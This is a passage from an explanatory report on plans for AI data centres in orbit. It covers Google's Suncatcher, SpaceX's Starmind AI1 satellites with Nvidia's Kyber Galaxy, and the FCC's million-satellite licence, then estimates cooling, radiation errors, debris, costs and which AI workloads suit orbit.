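Google has booked a larger launch before either the pair or the cluster has flown. Mediasat's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites* (2026) reports that a New Glenn rocket will launch in the first quarter of 2029 carrying only Suncatcher satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as a data-centre server rack. The companies have not disclosed the number of satellites or the price. A New Glenn exploded in May 2026, and in October Blue Origin promised to resume flights by the end of the year. Google expects orbital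 computing to become economical only in the 2030s, if launch prices fall far enough.

If each satellite carried one rack, and Google's racks are like the 120 kW ones in van Berkel's study, each satellite would need about 120 times the prototype's power and, by Turyshev's figures, some 680 square metres of solar panel. Arranged as a square, the panels would measure 26 m on a side, leaving about 75 m between the edges of satellites whose centres are 100 m apart. A cluster of 81 would draw nearly 10 MW, which is small for a data centre on the ground. Even at 40% of its nominal speed, the cluster would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a week.

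## SpaceX's Starmind satellites and Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy

SpaceX plans to put a whole rack of AI servers on each satellite, so that the processors can exchange data inside one box instead of across open space as in Google's cluster. The company calls the constellation Starmind and its first satellite design AI1. In late November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million of these satellites, and SpaceX expects the first to fly in 2027.

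SpaceX would also be its own customer. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot and needs computing power. TechBriefly (2026) calls this a $1.25 trillion deal, presumably the combined value of the two companies. According to ISS Tracker's *Nvidia unveils AI computing module for space-based data centers*, Musk merged them partly to pursue computing in orbit. The merged company also owns the rockets and the Starlink communication network.

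### How large AI1 is

Published figures for AI1 disagree mainly because SpaceX enlarged the design over the summer. Quartz (2026) reported that in June, shortly before going public, the company released a video of a satellite with an average computing load of 120 kW. TechSpot gave the radiator area as up to 110 square metres. On 16 July Musk announced that the satellite would have more power so that it could carry a complete NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 linked GPUs. This step is the least certain because it comes from BASENOR's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026), a post on a Tesla-accessory seller's blog. Engadget's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* gives the August figures, including 1,700 square feet (158 square metres) of radiator.

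| Design | Average computing load | Peak load | Solar array | Radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 120 kW | 150 kW | 150 kW | 110 m² |
| 16 July 2026 | about 160 kW | about 250 kW, with batteries | not given | not given |
| August 2026 | 175 kW | not given | 210 kW | 158 m² |

SpaceX's product page, *Starmind*, still listed the June figures after Musk's July announcement, and news reports continue to repeat them. The radiator and the load grew by nearly the same proportion, so the load per square metre of radiator rose only from 1.09 kW to 1.11 kW. This suggests that the engineers kept the same cooling design and made it larger.

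An AI server's power draw varies with its workload, and in the July figures the average is about two-thirds of the peak. SpaceX can therefore size the solar array for the average and use batteries to cover the peaks. Engadget reports that AI1 would face the Sun 98% of the time, so the batteries would also have to cover darkness totaling about a week a year.

In June SpaceX rated its panels at 250 W per square metre, close to what Gaalema and colleagues assumed for Starlink V3 and well below van Berkel's 400 W. At SpaceX's rating, a 210 kW array needs 840 square metres of panel. The June satellite measured 70 m by 20 m unfolded and would launch on Starship because it is too big for a Falcon 9. Notebookcheck gives its altitude as about 600 km.

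SpaceX also claims 70 kW of computing for each ton of satellite. If the August design keeps that ratio, AI1 weighs about 2.5 tonnes, including half a tonne for the computer. The other two tonnes must include 840 square metres of solar panel, 158 square metres of radiator, and the batteries, thrusters, lasers and frame. That averages 2 kg per square metre of panel and radiator, the weight of an aluminium sheet 0.75 mm thick, which leaves little mass for armour against debris.

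AI1 would send its results to the ground through laser links to Starlink satellites. A chatbot's output would easily fit, since a million word-pieces a second, at about four bytes each, come to only 32 megabits per second, and a laser link can carry 100 gigabits per second. Training one model across several AI1 satellites would need far faster links. A single satellite could train a model on its own 72 GPUs, however, and like the modern rack described earlier, it could pass the EU's threshold in about nineteen months. SpaceX and Nvidia have so far presented the satellites as machines for inference.

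### From Space-1 to Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia announced its first data-centre product for orbit, the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, in March 2026. Rubin is the GPU generation after Blackwell, and Vera is the general-purpose processor (CPU) that runs ordinary programs and feeds data to the GPUs. Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) describes Space-1 as a version of a six-chip platform that also includes networking chips. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) reports that Nvidia named Starcloud, Kepler Communications and Planet among the companies it was working with. At the time, customers could buy Nvidia's smaller edge processors but not Space-1.

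Nvidia claims that Space-1 offers up to 25 times the AI computing of an H100, the chip on Starcloud-1. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches space computing* specifies that the comparison is between one Rubin GPU and one H100, not between whole satellites. Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, and the fastest H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers, so the factor of 25 probably compares different precisions. At equal precision, Rubin would be at most about twelve times as fast.

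In August SpaceX and Nvidia agreed to develop AI1's computer together. Musk said SpaceX would use Nvidia GPUs exclusively, although SpaceX had promised on its product page that the satellite could take chips from any supplier. SpaceX also plans to make its own chips with Tesla, so it may not use only Nvidia's for long.

Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy on 1 December 2026 at its GTC conference in Washington. It uses Nvidia's NVLink to connect 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs into one machine. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* gives 32 CPUs, but Nvidia's announcement gives 36, the same number as in the rack used on the ground. Nvidia's product page also offers a much smaller version, in the class of a four-GPU system, and no longer leads with Space-1.

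The main change is size. Nvidia cut both mass and volume to a third of the ground version's, according to International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for high-performance computing, told reporters that the system weighs about half a tonne, so the ground version would weigh about 1.5 tonnes. A standard rack is about 60 cm wide, 1.1 m deep and 2.2 m tall, and a third of that volume is roughly a cube 80 cm on a side.

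NVIDIA describes this as "the same compute density" in a third of the size, but the density must have tripled, because the number of GPUs has not changed. At the same density, a third of the size would hold only a third of the computing. Mediasat reports it as the same computing in a third of the space.

Nvidia lists several other changes:

- **No cables.** The shaking of a launch can loosen connectors.
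- **Materials that release little gas.** In a vacuum, ordinary plastics and glues give off vapour that can settle on lenses and solar cells. A satellite that depends on lasers and sunlight has to avoid this.
- **Liquid cooling.** Fans are useless without air, so every part that gets hot has to pass its heat to the coolant.
- **Recovery from upsets.** The system detects faults caused by charged particles and resumes work.

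Steve Jurvetson, an early SpaceX investor, called the system "radiation-hardened" in a post reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Nvidia made the weaker claim of "radiation tolerance" in its announcement. Rubin is a commercial chip, not one specially designed to resist particle strikes, so Kyber Galaxy is almost certainly designed to recover from the errors these cause rather than prevent them all.

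### Whether the radiator is large enough

Nvidia's product page leaves the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling to its partners, so the radiator is SpaceX's job. Using the radiation law with an emissivity of 0.9, a panel of 158 square metres that radiates from both faces at 60 °C (333 K) sheds

2 × 158 × 0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 198,000 W

or 198 kW. That is 13% more than the average computing load of 175 kW, so the design is plausible.

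The margin has to cover heat the radiator absorbs from outside. If each face absorbs 34 W per square metre of the Earth's infrared, the figure Gaalema and colleagues give for a radiator at 600 km, the total heat to reject rises to about 186 kW and the radiator has to run at about 54 °C. SpaceX would also need to keep the radiator edge-on to the Sun. If one face pointed directly at the Sun and absorbed a tenth of the light, it would take in another 21 kW, and the radiator would need to be hotter than 60 °C.

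This calculation assumes that the 158 square metres counts only one face of the panel. Engineers sometimes count both. If SpaceX did so, the radiator would have only 158 square metres of emitting surface and would have to run at about 111 °C to shed 175 kW, far above the roughly 60 °C that Gaalema and colleagues estimate as the limit for coolant reaching an Nvidia GPU. At 97 °C, the chip temperature from Musk's post that van Berkel used, it would shed only 151 kW. Jurvetson's post describes a "double-sided" radiator, which supports the more favourable reading but doesn't settle how SpaceX counted the area.

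To run steadily at its 250 kW peak, the satellite would need its two-sided panel to reach about 80 °C, so it could sustain that peak only until the coolant grew too warm. SpaceX's June design had redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, according to Quartz. If a puncture closed off half the panel, the rest could shed about 99 kW of heat at 60 °C, and the operator would have to cut the computing load by nearly half.

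Satellites can shed heat through radiators, so the common objection that a vacuum traps heat, which Engadget notes, doesn't rule out AI1. But every extra kilowatt of computing needs nearly another square metre of radiator panel. SpaceX claims on its product page that orbit cuts the power spent on cooling by a factor of ten, because a satellite needs no chillers, fans or cooling towers. The pumps will use little power, but the radiators have to be launched.

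When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, introduced Space-1 in March, he said, "We have to figure out how to cool these systems out in space."

### Memory errors and their cost

Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that advanced chips are a poor choice for orbit. As transistors shrink, a memory cell needs less charge to represent a 1, so a particle can more easily flip it. But a smaller cell is also less likely to be hit, and only a test of Rubin itself can show which effect is larger. Lee accepts that modern computers can detect and sometimes correct such errors, but he told Engadget he is concerned that doing so "again and again" would make computing slower in orbit than on the ground.

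Google's beam test allows a rough estimate of the computing time lost to memory errors. If Rubin GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors as often as Google's TPU, behind the same heavy shielding, the 72 GPUs on one AI1 would together have about 245 a year, or one every 36 hours. If each error stopped the whole satellite for ten minutes, it would lose only about 41 hours a year, or 0.5% of its time.

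Silent errors could reduce the satellite's output much more. At the same rates, it would have about 650 a year, nearly two a day, and automatic recovery can't fix an error that nobody notices. For work that can't tolerate such errors, running everything twice and comparing the results would halve the output. Lee's objection therefore matters most for customers who need every answer to be right.

Enclosing a box 80 cm on a side in the heavy shielding from Google's estimate, 10 mm of aluminium, would add about 100 kg, a fifth of Kyber Galaxy's stated mass.

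Ordinary breakdowns add to this. Engadget cites a Meta study in which hardware failures interrupted training of the large language model Llama 3 as often as every three hours. That job used about 16,000 GPUs, so at the same rate a 72-GPU satellite would have an interruption about once a month. Permanent faults would accumulate on AI1.

### What has flown

Neither AI1 nor Kyber Galaxy has flown. Nvidia calls Kyber Galaxy "space-qualified", a term engineers normally use for hardware that has passed vibration, vacuum, temperature and radiation tests. Nvidia included no results from such tests in its announcement, and wrote that the partnership "will establish" a reference design. In August NVIDIA (2026) warned that many of its products "remain in various stages" and would be available only if and when it finished them. It attached a similar warning to Kyber Galaxy.

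Musk said in June that the satellite needs no new inventions and that much of its technology came from Starlink V3. SpaceX engineer Ian Dahl called AI1 simpler than a broadband satellite because it doesn't need the same large antennas. They have a point about the lasers, which Starlink satellites already use in large numbers.

The argument is weaker for cooling. Starlink V3 has about 250 square metres of solar panel, which would supply about 62 kW at SpaceX's rating, less than a third of the output of AI1's array. A broadband satellite also sends out part of its power as radio waves, while AI1 has to collect nearly all of its heat from a box smaller than a washing machine and a dryer side by side. The main cooling system of the International Space Station sheds about 70 kW, and AI1 would have to shed two and a half times as much without a crew.

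The closest precedent in AI computing, ADA Space's Libra, has cooling in the 10 kW class. Running a complete AI1 at full load for several days in a vacuum chamber would resolve much of the uncertainty about its cooling before launch. A radiation test would need a particle beam and Rubin chips, and Nvidia could publish the results as Google did.

### From one satellite to a gigawatt

A gigawatt of computing would take about 5,700 satellites at 175 kW each, with some 411,000 GPUs and nearly 5 square kilometres of solar panel in total. At 2.5 tonnes each, the satellites would weigh about 14,000 tonnes. If Starship carries 100 tonnes at a time, as SpaceX intends, launching them would take at least 140 flights, and more if the folded satellites fill the rocket before they reach its weight limit. The satellites are designed to last five years, so SpaceX would have to replace about 1,140 a year.

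SpaceX's record is 165 orbital flights in a year, all on Falcon 9 (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Musk aims to launch Starship 30 times a day by 2030. The million licensed satellites would together draw 175 GW, nearly nine times the average power that US data centres used in 2023.

BOL News' *Nvidia and SpaceX plan AI data centers in space* reports that SpaceX aims to add 1 GW a year and might spend $19 billion annually on Nvidia chips. That is about $3.3 million per satellite. GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu forecasts that SpaceX could have 5 GW in orbit by 2028. This would require more than 28,000 satellites within about two years of the first launch, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that nobody has yet tested the satellite in space.

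### Doubts about the schedule and the money

SpaceX gives late 2027 as the earliest date for mass production at a new factory in Bastrop, Texas. BOL News reports that the first Kyber Galaxy systems should launch in the third quarter of that year. Buck played down the risk of supply problems with the computer, telling reporters that its redesign had not required new manufacturing processes. But AI1 also depends on Starship. Engadget described the rocket as a work in progress and called the 2027 date optimistic even by Musk's standards. Starcloud-2, a far smaller satellite, has already been delayed from October 2026 to 2027.

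On the day of Nvidia's announcement, users of the betting site Polymarket put the chance of orbital data centres launching by the end of 2027 at 17%. Libra and Starcloud-1 have already reached orbit, so the bet must use a strict definition of an orbital data centre, and the figure is a rough sign of doubt about large systems.

SpaceX has been more cautious with investors than in its videos. It warned them that its plans for AI computing in orbit are technically complex and unproven, and may never become commercially viable (Reuters, cited in Via Satellite, 2026). Companies that sell shares routinely list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what SpaceX's engineers expect. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says more directly that companies are "wasting money" on a bubble.

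Lenders have a more specific objection. SpaceX is financing about $43 billion of Nvidia hardware through a deal called Project Saturn. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, from Tom's Hardware, compares it to an aircraft lease. A trust buys the chips, and SpaceX pays to use them for five years, even if they break or become obsolete. The chips are collateral, so if SpaceX stopped paying, the creditors could repossess and sell them.

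They could not do that with a chip in orbit. Some investors asked for a guarantee that the chips would stay on Earth, according to a Financial Times report of 20 November summarised in Mint's *Why are SpaceX lenders worried*. SpaceX says the chips will go to data centres on the ground, and the credit-rating agency Moody's expects them to go to sites in the United States. The Financial Times could not establish whether the final contracts include that guarantee.

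The deal covers ordinary Vera Rubin racks, which weigh about three times as much as Kyber Galaxy, so SpaceX would have to take out the GPUs and rebuild them into the space version before putting them on a satellite. Still, while investors were willing to lend SpaceX more than it first sought against chips on the ground, some wanted to exclude chips in orbit. If other lenders take the same view, SpaceX will have to pay for Starmind's computers with its own money or borrow against something other than the hardware.

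## The US licence for a million data-centre satellites

SpaceX can't operate Starmind satellites without a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to fly up to a million of them, and the FCC granted most of the request on 25 November in order DA 26-1273. The FCC called this the first US authorisation for a constellation of data centres in space, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026).

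### Why a radio regulator decides

Satellite operators have to track their satellites, check their condition and send them commands, and nearly all do this by radio. A US company may transmit from orbit only with the FCC's permission. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses rocket launches, but no US agency licenses computing in space as such.

The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a public notice of 4 February, confirms that Starmind's satellites would communicate mainly by laser. The FCC's rules define radio as frequencies below 3,000 GHz. Infrared lasers like those in Google's design work at around 193,000 GHz, so the main data links need no radio licence. The FCC ruled on the million satellites only because SpaceX wanted radio as a backup.

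### What SpaceX asked for

SpaceX asked to be exempt from three rules that discourage companies from reserving frequencies for satellites they never build. The FCC normally considers competing applications for the same frequencies together in a "processing round", requires a bond that the operator forfeits if it doesn't build the system, and sets deadlines for deployment.

In July the FCC replaced its satellite rules with a system it calls a "licensing assembly line", according to the National Law Review's *FCC Download* (2026). The old rules gave an operator six years to deploy half its satellites and nine to deploy all of them, while SpaceX's Starmind has twelve and fourteen. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026) reports that on 19 October SpaceX dropped its request for a full exemption from deadlines and asked for the new schedule. The FCC agreed,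 and waived the bond and the processing round. SpaceX gets no priority from this, and has to protect operators licensed in earlier rounds and coordinate with everyone else who uses the frequencies.

### Orbits, radio and deadlines

The licence covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, while the February notice went up to 2,000 km. SpaceX's filing lists six main bands. The lowest, at 550 to 568 km, is tilted about 30° to the equator, and the highest, at 967 to 1,002 km, is sun-synchronous. Satellites in the tilted orbits would not get near-constant sunlight, and SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbits.

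For the backup radio, the FCC allows 18.8 to 19.3 GHz down to the ground and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz up. Viasat, a satellite operator, and a trade group for wireless internet providers feared the combined interference from a million transmitters. The FCC considered it very unlikely that all the lasers would fail at once, and relied on conditions to deal with the rest:

- If another operator documents harmful interference, SpaceX must stop the transmissions at once until it has fixed the problem.
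- SpaceX can't demand protection from other operators' signals.
- It must coordinate with federal agencies, including those responsible for national security, before it transmits to the ground.
- It needs a ground-station licence before a Starmind satellite connects directly to any station.

tradingcenter.it's *SpaceX, via libera FCC a 1 milione di satelliti per data center* (2026), which goes through the order by page and paragraph, notes that the authorisation lapses if SpaceX misses a deadline. The table adds the number of Starship launches that each step implies, at 40 satellites per rocket (100 tonnes at 2.5 tonnes each). It leaves out replacements.

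| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites operating | Average added per year since the last deadline | Starship launches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | | |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 9 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 17 |

The first deadline is easy to meet. SpaceX expected to start deployment as early as 2028, according to its May share-offering documents, cited in CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*, and it has since moved the date up to 2027. The later deadlines are far beyond anything the company has done. With satellites lasting five years, a complete constellation would also need 200,000 replacements a year, or another 14 launches a day.

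The deadlines may turn out to be flexible, since in June the FCC's *Order* (2026) gave Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite broadband business, a limited waiver of its deployment deadline. SpaceX's licence runs for 15 years from the day the company certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in 2027, the licence will expire in 2042, only two years after the constellation is due to be complete.

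### Debris above and below 600 km

A dead satellite at 500 km usually falls back to Earth within years, because thin air slows it down. At 1,000 km that can take a thousand years or more. FCC rules therefore require operators in low orbit to bring their satellites down within five years of the end of their mission.

For satellites that operate above 600 km, SpaceX wants alternatives to re-entry, such as parking them in a disposal orbit around the Earth or sending them into orbit around the Sun. Solar orbit would keep their metal out of the atmosphere, but leaving Earth orbit from 1,000 km takes a velocity change of at least 3 km/s, more than ten times what re-entry takes. The FCC found that SpaceX had not shown that these options were safe and deferred its decision. SpaceX must apply to modify the licence, with a final debris plan, before it deploys anything above 600 km. This affects four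 of the six altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). In January, the FCC also deferred a decision on 14,988 Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for satellites below 600 km. SpaceX will test the satellites in a low orbit before raising them, steer them away from other objects and bring them down over the ocean at the end of their lives. It will also design them to burn up completely.

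How much depends on that steering can be seen from a rough estimate. A satellite that can't steer will collide with others at a rate of about

n × σ × v

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, σ the target area that two satellites present to each other and v their relative speed. A million satellites spread evenly between 500 and 1,002 km comes to about three per million cubic kilometres. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives their length as 70 to 75 m, so 1,000 square metres is a reasonable target area. At a relative speed of 10 km per second, each dead satellite would hit another about once a year if nobody moved out of its way. If 1% of the satellites failed in place, 10,000 would be adrift, and the others would have to avoid them for as long as they stayed up.

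The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had raised the same problem on 28 April. According to IBTimes UK, the office identified collisions and heat as major challenges for orbital data centres in its report and warned that crowded orbits could endanger crewed missions. Space stations fly at about 400 km, so every satellite that comes down from Starmind's orbits must pass through their altitude.

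In response to concerns about crowding, the FCC said that its rules don't limit how many satellites may share similar orbits, and that it would not create a limit in a decision on one application. It did order SpaceX to report every six months on close approaches, failures, re-entries, and the number and orbits of the satellites deployed. These reports would show a worsening failure rate early, but the FCC has not set a rate at which SpaceX would have to stop launching.

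### Is it a real plan?

Amazon Leo, which competes with Starlink, asked the FCC to reject the application. Via Satellite (2026) quotes its complaint that other operators would have to plan around "a constellation that may never exist". Amazon Leo also accused SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares, of a publicity exercise. While the case was still open, FCC chairman Brendan Carr publicly suggested in response that Amazon should concentrate on its own satellites.

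SpaceX had argued in its application that its launch record made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on 16 March, also cited the surging demand for AI computing. Neither argument shows that SpaceX can build a million satellites, but the FCC didn't require the company to show that. The FCC ruled that its authority over radio doesn't cover the economics of orbital data centres or whether they can shed their heat. It therefore set aside heat, one of the two major challenges that the congressional auditors had identified.

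The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and the campaign group DarkSky International objected that the waivers together removed every safeguard against claims based on unproven technology. The FCC answered that no rule limits the number of waivers and that it had often waived the same rules for untested ideas. One of its examples was Reflect Orbital, a start-up that wants to reflect sunlight onto the ground at night. But the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) for that company, issued in July, covered a single experimental satellite. Little is at risk if that company fails, so the waiver is a weak precedent for a million satellites.

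Amazon's concern is only partly resolved. SpaceX has no priority in these frequencies, so it can't use them to shut out rivals. But it also has no bond to lose, so it could hold the licence for seven years at little cost without building the constellation.

### Light, heat and the night sky

The American Astronomical Society (AAS), the main US organisation of professional astronomers, also petitioned the FCC to reject the plan. It objects to the large satellites' reflected sunlight, radio emissions and waste heat, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The higher a satellite flies, the longer it stays in sunlight after nightfall on the ground. If all million flew at 600 km, about 43,000 would be above the horizon at an average place at any moment, nearly three times the 15,000 satellites now in orbit.

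The concern about heat has a sound physical basis. A radiator at 60 °C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 8.7 micrometres, where the atmosphere is transparent and ground-based infrared telescopes observe.

SpaceX promised to coordinate with the National Science Foundation, which funds many US observatories, and the FCC considered that enough to protect optical astronomy. The FCC rejected the objection about heat because heat has nothing to do with SpaceX's use of radio. The Square Kilometre Array Observatory warned that the satellites themselves would reflect radio waves. The FCC dismissed this too, finding that the observatory had not provided technical evidence or tied the problem to SpaceX's transmissions.

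The AAS credited SpaceX with design changes that made Starlink satellites less disruptive, so voluntary cooperation can help. But it wanted a formal requirement to coordinate, and it argued that no other licensing agency can deal with these effects. SpaceX has little room to compromise on infrared emissions, because the satellites must shed heat to work.

### No environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental legal group, who say the FCC broke the law by not carrying out a review. The FCC holds that the act doesn't cover activity in space, outside US territory, and that the FAA is responsible for the effects of launches. Weeks earlier, the FCC had voted to exempt satellite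 licensing from NEPA reviews, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026).

This division of work seems to leave out what happens when satellites burn up. A full constellation would produce about 550 re-entries a day, which at 2.5 tonnes each would put half a million tonnes of material a year into the upper atmosphere. SpaceX promises that the satellites will burn up completely, which would protect people on the ground but leave all the metal in the air for a time. Earthjustice has good reason to say that somebody should study this before the numbers grow. It is less clear whether the law obliges the FCC to do so, because the effects begin in space and spread over the whole world.

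The head of the FCC's Space Bureau signed the order, so the commissioners have not voted on it. Opponents have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review it, and must do so before they can challenge it in court.

### Chips, customers and models

Báo Mới and tradingcenter.it report conditions on frequencies, interference, ground stations, deadlines, disposal and reporting. None of them concerns which chips SpaceX may fly, who may use them, which models may run on them or whether anyone must be able to switch them off. This is consistent with the FCC's view that cooling is outside its remit, which would put the choice of AI model outside it too.

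SpaceX intends to sell computing to consumers, companies and governments around the world. The closest the FCC comes to being able to shut the system down is its power to stop interference, but that power applies only to the backup radio. If SpaceX turned that radio off, the processors could keep running and the lasers could keep sending the results through Starlink.

The six-monthly reports will show how many data-centre satellites SpaceX has in orbit. Anyone who also knows the power of each model could use them to estimate the satellites' maximum computing capacity, though the FCC didn't intend the reports for this. The reports won't show how much of that capacity SpaceX uses, or for what.

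### Starcloud and Blue Origin

The FCC called SpaceX's authorisation the first for a constellation of this kind, so it had not granted Starcloud's application for 88,000 satellites or Blue Origin's for 51,600 by 25 November. Blue Origin's application was open to objections in May, when the American Astronomical Society (2026) filed comments on it.

Blue Origin wants the same frequencies as SpaceX and would also rely mainly on lasers. The astronomers warn that transmitters leak faint signals at multiples of their main frequency, and the AAS says these signals can fall into bands reserved for radio astronomy. Four times 18.8 to 19.3 GHz, for example, is 75.2 to 77.2 GHz, and the same calculation applies to Starmind.

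The FCC's reasoning in the SpaceX case should help both rivals, because the agency has accepted waivers for unproven systems and declined to judge their economics, cooling or effect on infrared telescopes. Disposal could be harder for Blue Origin. CircleID's *Satellite Industry Heats Up as Amazon, SpaceX and Blue Origin Compete* gives the company's altitudes as 300 to 1,100 miles (about 480 to 1,770 km), with most satellites above those that provide broadband. The FCC would probably want a final debris plan for most of Blue Origin's satellites before launch, as it does for Starmind above 600 km.

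The three companies have together asked for about 1.14 million satellites. The FCC judges each application separately and has refused to limit satellite numbers in an individual licence, so any cap on the total would have to come from a new general rule or from Congress.

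## Which AI work suits orbit, and what it costs

All AI work in orbit so far has run on satellites in the 10 kW class or smaller. SpaceX's AI1, the most powerful satellite anyone has designed, has not run any AI work yet.

| Case | Chips | Power | Links | Has run | Only planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge processors (Φsat-2, CogniSAT-6) | one Myriad 2 or Myriad X | about 2 W for the Myriad 2 | radio to the ground | detecting clouds, ships, fires and marine pollution; choosing where to point | corrected marine detector; alerts between spacecraft |
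| Starcloud-1 | one H100, four smaller GPUs | about 1 kW | radio to the ground | Gemma, nanoGPT training, radar analysis | steady service for other spacecraft, from Starcloud-2 on |
| Three-Body and Star Compute | mostly undisclosed; Libra equals up to 16 H100s | Libra in the 10 kW class | lasers, up to 100 gigabits per second | fire and water maps, Qwen3, 45 minutes of training on Libra | forecasts from orbit; thousands of satellites |
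| Google's Suncatcher prototype | four TPUs, one running at a time | at most 1 kW | ground stations | Gemma 4 | training across two satellites, later 81 |
| SpaceX's AI1 | 72 Rubin GPUs | 175 kW on average | lasers to Starlink | nothing | inference for SpaceX and its customers |

### Data moved per unit of computing

Power and cooling limit every job in orbit, but jobs differ widely in how much data they have to move. Turyshev measures this as the number of bits that cross between space and the ground for each joule the computers use. The satellite's link limits this number. He estimates that a 100-gigabit laser link to one ground station averages 7 gigabits per second, so a satellite that draws 175 kW can move at most 40,000 bits per joule.

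The table applies the same measure to four jobs. For training, the bits counted are those sent between satellites. The first three figures come from the examples below, which use illustrative sizes, and the last comes from van Berkel's model.

| Job | Where the data starts | Bits moved per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ships in radar data, sending down only the list | orbit | under 0.1 |
| Reading a million documents overnight | ground | about 180 |
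| Answering a user's question | ground | about 900 |
| Training a trillion-parameter model across 8,000 satellites | ground | over 30 million |

Filtering sensor data suits orbit best because the data is already there. The radar satellite that Starcloud's Philip Johnston describes collects 5 GB a second but sends only one gigabit a second to the ground. One minute of its data is 300 GB, which takes 40 minutes to send by radio. With five ten-minute ground contacts a day, the last of it arrives about 15 hours after the first contact begins. A 100-gigabit laser would pass the same data to a nearby 8 kW computing satellite in 24 seconds. If that satellite searched the data for a minute and found 200 ships, the list would be 4 KB at 20 bytes per ship, which a slow radio relay could send down in four seconds. The list would reach the ground about a minute and a half after the laser transfer began.

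The data for a user's question starts and ends on the ground, so orbit has no such advantage. Suppose someone gives a chatbot a document of 2,000 word-pieces and gets an answer of 500. At four bytes each, that is 8 KB up and 2 KB down. If the route through Starlink is 5,000 km each way, light takes 33 milliseconds for the round trip. A model that produces 50 word-pieces a second takes ten seconds to answer, so the user would hardly notice the distance. If an AI1 satellite produced a million word-pieces a second across all its users, the answer would use about 90 joules. The exchange would use roughly 2% of what the laser in Turyshev's example could carry.

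The job also has to fit on one satellite, because the links between satellites are slow. Van Berkel estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model, with eight copies to spread the load, takes a handful of racks. He thinks more efficient chips could soon fit all of that on one satellite. The slow links would then not matter, because memory speed would limit the work, as it does on the ground.

Batch inference, meaning work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive, is the easiest kind of AI work to move from the ground to orbit. The job can stop when the satellite gets hot or loses contact, and another satellite can take over if one fails. A million documents of 10,000 word-pieces each come to 40 GB, which Turyshev's laser could send up in under a minute. Reading them at a million word-pieces a second would take nearly three hours.

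When a large model is trained across many satellites, exchanging data can take much longer than computing. Van Berkel considers a trillion-parameter model on 8,000 satellites, each as powerful as a 120 kW rack. One training step on a million word-pieces takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the satellites would finish in three milliseconds. They would then have to exchange about 12 TB between the two halves of the cluster. With 100-gigabit lasers and the satellites arranged in a cube, the exchange would take 1.2 seconds, 400 times as long as the computing. With the satellites in a flat sheet, it would take over five seconds. At the 10 terabits per second that Google's team wants, the cube would still need 12 milliseconds, four times as long as the computing.

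Van Berkel concludes that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within three years and that even ten years looks optimistic. He calls his model crude, and two of its assumptions could change. A larger batch of text per step would reduce the traffic in proportion, though too large a batch makes training less effective. He also assumes averaging after every step and sees no obvious alternative, but DiLoCo and similar methods would remove much of the penalty if they work at this scale.

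RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026) treats processing data produced in space as a separate bet from competing with data centres on the ground. Turyshev makes the same distinction. He considers processing for other spacecraft and computing aboard relay satellites credible early uses. He thinks serving users on the ground makes sense only if there is little data to move, the hardware is long-lived and in constant use, and launches are very cheap.

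### One gigawatt for five years

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares six ways of supplying 1 GW of AI computing for five years. Chips and servers cost $25.6 billion in all six, and the last column excludes that cost.

| Site | Total ($ billion) | Without chips ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the power grid | 37.6 | 12.0 |
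| Ground, own solar panels and batteries | 42.5 | 16.9 |
| Ground, own solar panels with gas backup | 36.8 | 11.2 |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | 48.2 | 22.6 |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | 35.0 | 9.4 |
| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | 30.3 | 4.7 |

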